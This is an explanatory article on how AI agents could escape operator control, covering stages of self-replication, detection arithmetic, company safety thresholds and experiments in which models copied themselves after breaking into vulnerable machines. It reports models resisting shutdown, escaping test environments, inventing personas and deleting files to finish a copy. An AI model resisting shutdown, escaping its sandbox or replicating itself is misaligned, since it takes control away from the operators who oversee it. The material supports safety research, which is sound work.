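# How an AI agent could become independent of its operators: proposed stages, evidence and safeguards

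## What an AI agent needs to run and who controls it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a user gives an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. The agent's operator is the company or person who runs it and has the authority to change or stop it. Most of the time, people give that authority little thought because the operator owns or rents everything the agent depends on.

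Safety researchers have asked whether an agent could move in stages from systems its operator controls to hosting the operator cannot switch off. According to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' servers, and the UK's AI Security Institute then reported that agents had invented online personas to gain access to real people and firms. How close any such agent came to independence depends on which of the resources it needed to run were no longer under its operator's control.

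### The parts of a running agent

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. For most of the strongest commercial models, the developer keeps the file, sometimes sharing the hosting with a cloud company, and does not give it to customers. Customers' software sends text to a distant server and gets text back. If the developer shuts off that service, every agent that relies on it stops working, even if the rest of the agent's software runs elsewhere. With open-weight models, anyone can download the file, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

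An AI model needs a computer with specialised processors and a great deal of memory to run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of their open-weight models on two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the smaller ones on a single processor. This hardware is well beyond an ordinary laptop, but any business can rent it. The machine's owner, usually a cloud company or the developer, can stop the model by cutting the power or ending the rental. Someone who has kept a copy of the model's weights elsewhere could then run it again on another suitable machine.

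The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model alone only turns text into more text, so the harness executes the commands in that text and returns the results. Operators write or install the harness, and they can edit the instructions, remove a tool or close the program. If they close it, the model still answers other users, but the agent that was working on the task, with its record of progress, stops running. Air and colleagues therefore say that copying an agent requires moving its weights, harness and prompts.

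An agent needs network access to reach anything beyond its own machine, and whoever administers the network decides what it can reach. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems, depends heavily on these decisions. If the connection is lost, an agent whose model runs on the developer's servers cannot act, but one whose model runs locally can keep working with only local files and programs.

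An agent also needs passwords and keys, which other services use to identify the customer it acts for. The operator gives these to the agent, and the service that issued them can revoke them. Each revocation removes only one kind of access, so an agent that loses access to a mailbox may still be able to edit documents.

An agent also needs someone to pay for its rented processors, model use and subscriptions, which are normally charged to the operator's card or company account. Providers suspend the service if payments stop, but some allow a grace period first, so cutting off payment is usually the slowest of the controls.

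Suppose a bakery uses an agent to track its stock and order flour. If the mill cancels the agent's login, the agent can still count sacks and draft orders but cannot place them. Then the bakery's internet connection fails, and the agent stops until it is restored, because the model runs in a distant data centre. Later, the owner's card expires and the provider suspends the account. The owner renews the card, decides that the agent buys too much rye, and removes the program, while the model continues to serve other customers. After the owner reinstalls the program, the data centre loses power, and the agent stays offline until the provider restarts it. Finally, the developer withdraws the model, and the owner has to choose another.

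### Independence as a matter of degree

The bakery's agent has several points at which a single party can stop it. An agent is independent to the extent that no single party can stop it. This definition depends on how many ways there are to stop the agent and who controls them, not on what the agent is trying to do.

An agent running on a closed commercial model has very little independence, since its developer, its operator and the owner of the hardware can each shut it down. If it runs on an open-weight model on a rented server, the developer can no longer do so, but the hosting company and the customer still can. If a hobbyist runs the same model on a computer at home, neither the developer nor a cloud company can stop it, but it is still hardly independent because the hobbyist can shut it down. Any model that people can download is already normally outside its developer's control, which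 is easy to confuse with being outside everyone's control.

Air and colleagues point out that if an agent spreads by itself, no one can contain it at a single point, because every copy must be disabled. The owners of the host machines could still stop it by all turning their machines off, but it would be difficult to find every copy and get the owners to act. A switch is also of little use to someone who does not know there is anything to switch off, so the operator's control depends on noticing the agent as well as on ownership.

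METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a similar graded idea in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report considers rogue deployments, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It distinguishes the ability to start one from the ability to make it robust against varying degrees of security and monitoring.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

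Phrases such as "rogue AI" cover events that leave the operator in very different positions. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) proposed four types, warning that without finer distinctions people would misunderstand each other, overreacting to some events and underreacting to others.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut regards the damage as enormous but largely manageable. An agent can break into a system and badly harm the victim while the operator still holds the agent's weights, controls its hardware and pays its bills.

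An agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of its sandbox and reaches systems that its operator meant to keep it away from. The operator has then lost control over the agent's network access but may still control the hardware, in which case an operator who notices the breakout can end the run.

In a full escape, the agent runs on outside hosting that its operator does not control. This is the case people usually have in mind when they imagine an AI "getting away", and it is the only one of the four in which the operator cannot shut the agent down directly. In insider infiltration, agents run inside the developer's company without authorisation. The developer owns every machine involved and could stop the agents at once if someone there knew about them.

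By 9 October 2026, when Sourbut published the classification, breaking in and breaking out had both happened. The running example is the attack that year on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Sourbut judged that full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". Two other findings from 2026 bear on how near they were. METR concluded that agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR was assessing what could have happened, not reporting that it had. In May, Air and colleagues described open-weight models copying themselves from machine to machine. This was not full escape, because the researchers had ordered the copying, supplied the target machines and ended the chain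 themselves.

### Whether an agent could, and whether it would

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Air and colleagues distinguish a system's capability to do this (whether it can succeed if it tries) from its propensity (whether it tries). Their experiment measured capability, so an operator can infer little from a high score about whether the same model would copy itself without being asked.

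A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* made a similar point about the July disclosures. The expert argued that inadequate containment is not evidence that an AI chose to escape, and blamed careless engineering and a system that did what it was told. This is a fair warning against inferring motives from outcomes, but it is less reassuring about control, because an operator needs the boundary to hold whether a settled aim or an ordinary task leads the agent to it.

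An old argument, however, holds that having goals should be almost enough to give an agent a propensity to keep itself running. Steve Omohundro made it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) illustrates it with a chess program whose only purpose is to win. The program has a reason to avoid being turned off during a game, because it could then make no further moves. Stuart Russell's version, which Tarsney borrows, is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In both examples the machine has to keep running to achieve its goal, even if it doesn't fear death or value life. Philosophers call something that helps achieve many different goals a convergent instrumental goal. Omohundro's list of these also included greater efficiency, more resources and protection of the goal itself from change.

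Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays the reasoning out in steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving the goal by preserving itself.
2. So, over that range, agents are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So, over that range, agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

The main objection to the step from 1 to 2 is that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help with most people's projects, but few people set out to become billionaires because trying takes time and will probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a stockpile of resources, and gathering one would delay the delivery. Similarly, whether it makes sense for an agent to resist being stopped depends on what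 resisting would require, how likely it is to work and what else the agent could be doing.

Gallow also tests the claim formally, representing an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected number. Gallow assumes that we know nothing about the desires and treats them as a random draw from all the possible ones. For any two acts whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many of these functions give the first a higher expected number, and infinitely many give the second a higher one. Gallow grants that this leaves open which choice is likelier, so the paper also examines the probabilities. It finds no grounds for giving better than even odds to choices that promote the agent's survival, but it does find biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having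 more choices later.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that the argument does not depend on goals being drawn at random. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down before then sets the goal back, however possible goals are distributed. That seems right, and it fits real agents better, since operators give them tasks that take time rather than goals chosen at random. But it establishes only step 1, because an early shutdown can be a loss without being worth preventing. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, so knowing that survival helps one goal does not show whether the goals taken together favor survival.

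Tarsney takes a middle position. He argues that power, which includes being around to act, is a convergent goal under a precise definition, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without already knowing its final goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, unlike the one in the bakery example.

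A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad examines, gives conditions under which an agent would reliably resist shutdown. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, interfere to make someone less likely to press it, or act to make a press more likely. Thornley proves from six assumptions that an agent will reliably interfere if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, and will reliably seek the press if it has the opposite preference. Some natural replies reject one of these assumptions, that the agent cares only about the results of tampering and not about the tampering itself. Thorstad starts with a dog that would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth but drops it on request. This suggests that what an agent prefers in general can differ from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop.

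Experiments on shutdown give some evidence of which kind of preference language models have. In the test that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still managed to answer later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were explicitly told to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. A Google DeepMind team then gave three leading models clearer instructions that explained how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

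Thorstad concludes that the test shows resistance in some models and some situations, but little about high-stakes cases. Much of what looked like self-preservation may have been uncertainty about which of two instructions took priority. The models also date from 2025, so the percentages don't measure how current agents behave. Operators might worry most that three of the most capable models of the time usually kept working when given only a task and a notice that the session was about to end.

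## The stages proposed in 2023 and how they are used now

The shutdown experiments tested what models would do when someone told them to stop. Whether an agent could keep itself running without its operator is a question about capability, and researchers already had a test for that in 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the worry about self-replicating machines to the late 1940s, when John von Neumann asked whether a machine could reproduce itself. It also cites the Asilomar principles of 2017, in which scientists and industry leaders warned about systems that copy and improve themselves. Neither von Neumann's question nor the principles included a way to check a particular system.

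### Twelve tasks and a threshold

In 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, published its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The report uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for three abilities: acquiring resources, making copies of oneself, and adapting to unfamiliar problems in the real world. ARC Evals described the work as a pilot study in its announcement, *ARC Evals new report*. It was already evaluating models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the idea could quickly influence company policy.

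The ARC Evals researchers built four agents, each combining a model such as GPT-4 with a harness that let it run commands and use a web browser. They gave each agent twelve tasks, ranging from looking up facts on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, which tricks people by email into giving up their passwords. The agents failed at various simple tasks, and the researchers concluded that the agents could complete only the easiest ones. They also warned that the results gave little assurance that the next generation of models, or even the same models after more training, would fail too. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* later reproduced results from the report with a separate agent, so the failures were probably not specific to ARC Evals' harness.

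In *Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an ARC Evals researcher tried to define how much ability is too much, a threshold that the twelve scores don't provide. The researcher stressed that this was a rough attempt and not an official definition. The imagined agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, some money and a copy of its own weights and harness. To cross the threshold, it must earn more than its upkeep costs, spend the surplus on more computing power, and install copies of itself on it. Each copy must end up with roughly the resources that the original started with. The agent must also cope with ordinary changes, such as a website closing or a competitor making its line of work less profitable, and be plausibly able to withstand opposition.

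An agent in that position has already made what Sourbut calls a full escape. The threshold therefore concerns whether an escaped agent could support itself and spread. A model's score doesn't indicate whether it could escape its developer's systems.

The researcher also made the threshold easier for the agent to meet, because nobody can safely test in a laboratory whether a system would evade the police or amass a fortune. The threshold requires only a few copies, on the assumption that a system able to make a few could make many. Resilience has to be plausible, not proven. The researcher also limited how much the world may change and assumed favourable conditions wherever real testing would be unsafe. These choices make the threshold more likely to give a warning too early than too late.

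The suggested tasks fall into two groups. The first covers basic use of websites, installing software and fixing small faults, which almost any agent above the threshold should manage. Failing these tasks is good evidence that an agent is below the threshold, but passing them is weak evidence that it is above, because they don't test whether it can earn money or deal with serious obstacles. The second group is harder, and an agent could fail some of its tasks and still be above the threshold. The researcher proposed that a developer could write tasks of about this difficulty and make sure that no agent built on its models passed more than some fraction of them, such as half. Much of the later argument about replication comes from people treating a pass on the easy tasks as proof that an agent is above the threshold.

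### What each stage depends on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later divided replication in a similar way in its RepliBench tests. The four domains are obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying onto that computing power, and persisting there. Combining these with the 2023 threshold, which puts more weight on income, gives five broad stages.

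| Stage | What it depends on | Once or sustained | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Access to private weights, or an open-weight model | Once | The developer, while the weights are private |
| Obtaining money | Paid work, a human backer or crime | Sustained | Customers, financial firms, police |
| Obtaining computers | Money, or the use of someone else's hardware | Sustained | Cloud companies and other hardware owners |
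| Installing a copy | Weights, a harness and a suitable machine | Once for each copy | The machine's owner, network administrators |
| Staying in operation | Continued hosting and the ability to adapt | Sustained | Anyone who finds the agent and controls something it needs |

The order of the stages is only partly fixed. An agent can't install a copy until it has weights to copy and a computer to put them on, but it could obtain those two in either order. It usually needs money before it can get computers, because providers charge for them. If someone else supplies the computers, the agent might not need money until later, or at all.

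Some stages can be unnecessary. Nobody has to steal the weights of an open-weight model, and an agent with a human backer does not have to earn money. According to the 2023 post, a person could even install a copy on the agent's behalf. Because human help can replace several stages, it is not a separate stage in this scheme.

The weights are the hardest thing for an agent to do without. Pan and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models because a copy that relied on a developer's server would stop, along with the original, if the developer closed that server. They define self-replication as making a separate, running copy that has the same functions and would carry on if the original stopped. This definition does not require earning money or surviving opposition, so it requires much less than the 2023 threshold. They report that 11 of 32 systems copied themselves, in each case to a machine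 that the system could already reach.

An agent needs to obtain weights only once, but it must keep paying rent for the hardware it runs on. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) explains that if a suitable processor costs a dollar an hour, the agent must earn at least a dollar an hour, continuously and by itself. An agent that earns less runs down its starting funds, while one that earns more can pay for a second copy, which can pay for a third. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually.

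A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball* doubts that the surplus would last. Companies can run agents that earn money and rent more servers before any agent can do so alone. Competition among these companies would lower the price of AI services, or raise the price of computing, until the two were equal. An escaped agent selling the same services would then earn enough to keep running but not to grow. This standard economic argument about free entry into a market seems right for honest work, but it applies less well to income from crime, where legitimate companies do not compete.

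### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an agent must complete five steps to become independent and has an 80 per cent chance of success at each, regardless of how the other steps go. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 95 per cent a step, the chance is about 77 per cent. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore greatly improve the chance of completing them all, and a model can look competent at every step but still usually fail overall.

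People often use this sum to reassure, and sometimes to alarm. It depends on assumptions that real attempts would break.

One is independence. The skills that help an agent with one step often help with the next, so successes tend to cluster. Suppose half of all attempts are made by a strong agent that completes each step 99 per cent of the time, and half by a weak one that completes each step 61 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 80 per cent, but the chance of completing all five rises to about 52 per cent. Steps can also conflict, as when an early shortcut causes a later failure. If all we know is that each of five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chance of completing all five could be anything from zero to 80 per cent. At 95 per cent a step, the range is 75 to 95 per cent, so how the steps are linked matters most when agents are only moderately reliable.

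The calculation also assumes only one try at each step. If an agent can try twice, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, an 80 per cent step becomes a 96 per cent step and the whole chain succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. Software can easily retry, and many agents can try at once. But retrying helps only when failure is partly due to chance, so an agent that lacks necessary knowledge will keep failing.

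Detection, by contrast, lowers the chance of success, because a failed attempt may alert someone. If half of all failures lead a person to end the whole attempt, and the agent tries again after the others, each step eventually succeeds about 89 per cent of the time, and all five about 55 per cent. If every failure led to a shutdown, the figure for all five would return to 33 per cent. The simple product therefore applies when defenders notice every failure and always act on it.

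Finally, the stages that an agent must sustain don't fit a list of steps. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of discovery and removal each day has less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, it has a 69 per cent chance of lasting that long. Once there are several copies, the fate of any one of them matters less than whether each copy, on average, produces more than one successor before somebody removes it. If the average is below one, the population dies out.

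### Test scores up to late 2025

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the clearest public record of how models scored on the separate stages. It covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, including simplified versions of buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

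The five top-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto the computers and keeping access to them. A model's weakest step matters more than its average score, because its chance of completing the whole chain can't be higher than its chance of completing that step. For example, a model that always obtained computers but kept access to them one time in five would complete the chain at most one time in five.

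The institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence unnoticed. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. As Air and colleagues point out, RepliBench scores the skills as separate tasks and never in one continuous run, so estimating the chance of replication from a 60 per cent score on the tasks requires the same assumptions as the chain arithmetic.

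Retries also make the scores harder to interpret. Air and colleagues cite an earlier RepliBench result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 task families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries, so a model with only a 7 per cent chance on each try would score above 50 per cent if the tries were independent. Whether this counts as being able to do the task depends on whether the model would get ten tries in the real world.

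The institute says that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities, so these scores may be too low. On a separate test of software engineering, it found that better harnesses had raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent in late 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models could do few of the sub-tasks needed for replication. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies did not publish enough detail about their harnesses for others to repeat the tests, which matters because a model that fails with one harness may succeed with another.

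The scores also leave out every model released after October 2025. In Air and colleagues' experiments of May 2026, later models from the same families copied a whole system far more often than their predecessors, which suggests that the weakness at the copying stage was already decreasing. The experiments provide little evidence about persistence, because nobody was trying to remove the copies.

### Replication in company safety policies

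A threshold matters in practice when a company promises to act on reaching it. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment on catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). Autonomous replication was one of the policy's triggers for ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help with the commitments, particularly on evaluating autonomous capabilities.

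By the time of the Claude 3 models, the trigger was numerical. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, a model crossed the boundary if it passed at least half of the replication tasks, where passing meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. IAPS objected that this was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. Arithmetic supports the objection, because the same test result is compatible with very different outcomes. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success at each of five independent steps would complete all five once in 100,000 attempts if it had one try per step, but about 12 per cent of the time if it had ten tries per step with no penalty for failure.

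In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced the trigger with what the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would no longer take effect automatically. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3. The same revision also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

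Air and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the checkpoint too, leaving replication out of the thresholds entirely. The version that took effect in July 2026 does not restore it. Two of that version's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns automated research. The fourth reflects a shift in focus from agents that escape to agents that remain in use. It covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where such systems might influence how developers train their successors.

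OpenAI made the same change in one step. Its earlier framework, as Pan and colleagues describe it, listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among the critical risks of model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, so OpenAI measures it before covered releases and prepares safeguards for set levels of capability. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, whose risks OpenAI works to understand and measure. According to Air and colleagues, this means that replication no longer delays a release.

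OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these five criteria replication failed to meet. It said that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough, and that both could qualify for tracking later.

OpenAI also defines replication more narrowly than ARC Evals did. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must do all this without using capabilities from the tracked categories, which include cybersecurity. An agent that spread by breaking into computers would therefore largely fall under the cybersecurity rules, which still require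 safeguards. This makes the demotion less drastic than it looks, although an agent that rented its computers would not fall under those rules. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers loss of control, which it defines partly as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

### Whether replication should have kept its place

The best argument for the demotion was made before OpenAI's decision, in the first reply to *We might be dropping the ball*. The commenter argued that an escaped agent would live at the fringes of society, constantly fending off people trying to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less computing power. If it grew large enough to spend large sums, it would have to fool law enforcement as well. People would also be deliberately giving millions of other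 models sensitive work, including the development of better AI. If some of those models were misaligned, they would have better access and more resources than the escaped agent, and nobody would be hunting them.

The same commenter argued that replication had begun as a benchmark that was concrete, fairly easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, but that people had come to treat it as a threat in its own right. This fits Anthropic's explanation of its first trigger and the 2023 post, whose easier tasks were never meant to be sufficient. A company that imposed burdensome safeguards whenever a model could install software and open an account would be setting a very low threshold.

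Segerie argued that replication deserves more attention because it would be hard to reverse. If an open-weight model could support itself and adapt to avoid removal, people would already hold copies of it that no one could recall, and a single surviving agent could start the spread again. Selection would then favour copies that were good at preserving themselves, whatever goals the first one had. If agents reached full adaptation, including successful hiding and resistance to shutdown, Segerie put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60 per cent. He expected early versions to be "very dumb" and possibly stoppable. In May 2024 he guessed that the world had between six months and five years. The six months passed without such an agent appearing, and the five years end in 2029.

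In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi strongly objected to OpenAI moving replication and long-range autonomy down to research categories in its new framework. He accepted that they were distinct threats but thought the claim that they were too immature to track was clearly false, since autonomy was improving rapidly and the first RepliBench results had come out that same week. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also by a critic of the company, welcomed the research categories in general but worried that models might undermine safeguards in ways that were hard to notice.

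OpenAI and thezvi were partly talking about different things. RepliBench makes the skills measurable, which meets one of OpenAI's five criteria. It doesn't explain how a self-supporting agent would go on to cause harm on the scale OpenAI's criteria require, which is the part the company called immature.

The arguments for demoting replication are good reasons to rank it below other dangers and to stop using the 2023 tasks as a trigger, but weaker reasons to have no threshold at all. The commenter who called the threat overrated made an exception for superintelligent systems, whose escape would be "pretty terrible", and Anthropic rejected the trigger only at the levels it had first considered. Both positions seem to support a higher threshold. Anthropic has not set one for replication, and OpenAI has said only that it might track replication in future. Even a well-chosen threshold would bind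 only the company that adopted it, and Segerie's main worry was open-weight models.

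## Experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines

Open-weight models are also the easiest to test for replication, because a researcher can put a whole model on one machine and see whether it copies itself to another. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested 32 models this way. They gave each model the same general-purpose harness and ten attempts, with a limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest. An attempt succeeded if a second model and harness were running on the target machine at the end and answered a greeting.

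### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

Of the eleven models that succeeded at least once, the best two, one from the French company Mistral and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights file), small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark generally succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.69. Some of the 21 models with no successes may also have been able to copy themselves, because a model with a one in ten chance of success will fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time.

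The task was easier than the word "self-replication" suggests. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself and gave it valid credentials for requesting a second machine, so it didn't have to break into a system or deceive anyone. The second machine was a separate compartment of the same physical server and had a suitable processor. The agent's own files included a script for starting the model. The agent still had to do roughly the work of a junior administrator given undocumented programs: work out how its files fitted together, notice missing software and recover from its errors.

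Pan and colleagues also made copying harder, for example by leaving too little disk space on the target machine. The one system they tested this way sometimes overcame these obstacles by stopping other programs or deleting existing files. On a real machine, the owner of those files would probably notice, so an agent that does this may complete its copy more often but lose it sooner.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from September 2025, also included closed models. It tested eight models on five tasks each and recorded 26 successes out of a possible 40. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and three Claude models passed two each.

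Not all of those 26 successes involved copying. Only two of the five tasks required the agent to copy anything, once within its own folder and once to a neighbouring compartment. The other three required it to start a program and keep it running, and in some of them a harmless, unrelated program was enough. The test machines had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a leading model, so the agents copied their own code, not the weights. Such a copy would not meet Pan and colleagues' definition. The benchmark's scale has levels for spreading to remote machines, but none of the tasks reaches them.

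The overall score used by Raizada and colleagues is also a poor guide to which model is likelier to spread. They score each task on speed, economy and other qualities as well as success, then multiply the five task scores and take the fifth root. Low scores pull this average down sharply. For example, three scores of 60 and two of 1 give about 12, where an ordinary average gives 36. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but scored 7.58 because it was slow and wasteful on two of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only two tasks and scored 52.76.

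### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could break into a machine and copy a model onto it. Neither earlier study had included the break-in. Air and colleagues put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. They instructed the agent to get into the second machine, take control of it and install a working copy of a model and its harness. They tracked each run through eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying, and counted a run as successful only if the newly installed model answered requests.

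The table gives the results for the first target. Air and colleagues report success rates that exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The last column gives the rates with those runs included.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
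| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months. Each model made 36 attempts, so chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, though it could explain smaller ones. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of its 36 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 50 per cent, so the equal figures for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B show only that the two were in the same range.

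### Where the runs failed

The milestones show which part of the job improved. These are counts of runs, again without refusals.

| Model | Attempted the task | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
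| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

Opus 4 could already break into this easy target every time, so later Claude models improved only at moving the very large file of model weights and getting the model to run. Most of Opus 4's runs failed while it was moving the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but then failed to get the installed model to answer. Opus 4.6, released three months later, mostly did both, and the success rate rose from 16 to 81 per cent.

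The Qwen models failed at different stages. The largest took control of the target 30 times but began copying in only 15 of those runs. It moved the weights in nine, and all nine copies worked. Qwen3.6-27B seldom had trouble moving the weights, but failed more often at breaking in and at starting the model afterwards.

Air and colleagues say that when copying failed, it was usually because the run exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once or because a transfer took too long. They distinguish these causes from limits of capability. That distinction seems a little generous, since an agent operating on its own would have to keep track of long jobs all the time. Still, these causes suggest that a better harness could raise the success rates without any change to the model.

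### What the success rates leave out

Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of capability, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. But it makes the figures less useful to an operator who wants to know how a model will respond when someone asks it to copy itself. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs and, with refusals included, did worse than Qwen3.6-27B. However, refusals were inconsistent, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

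The targets were also much easier than a company's real systems. Each had a single, simple weakness and no further defences, and held login details that a real web application would rarely expose. The agent did not have to find a target, and the target machine had processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues expect that finding reachable, poorly protected machines with such processors would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

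In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected much less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring. His objection applies most directly to the break-in, and the milestones show that the differences between the Claude models' results did not come from that step. Monitoring would also affect the copying. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably look suspicious. The largest Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes.

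The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own models' weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. This is not self-replication in Pan and colleagues' sense, because the copy lacks the abilities of the original. The 81 per cent success rate therefore applies only to the first generation. The Qwen model would have to make any further copies, and it succeeded 19 per cent of the time on the same target. If those rates held and each model had one try, a second generation would follow about 15 per cent of the time.

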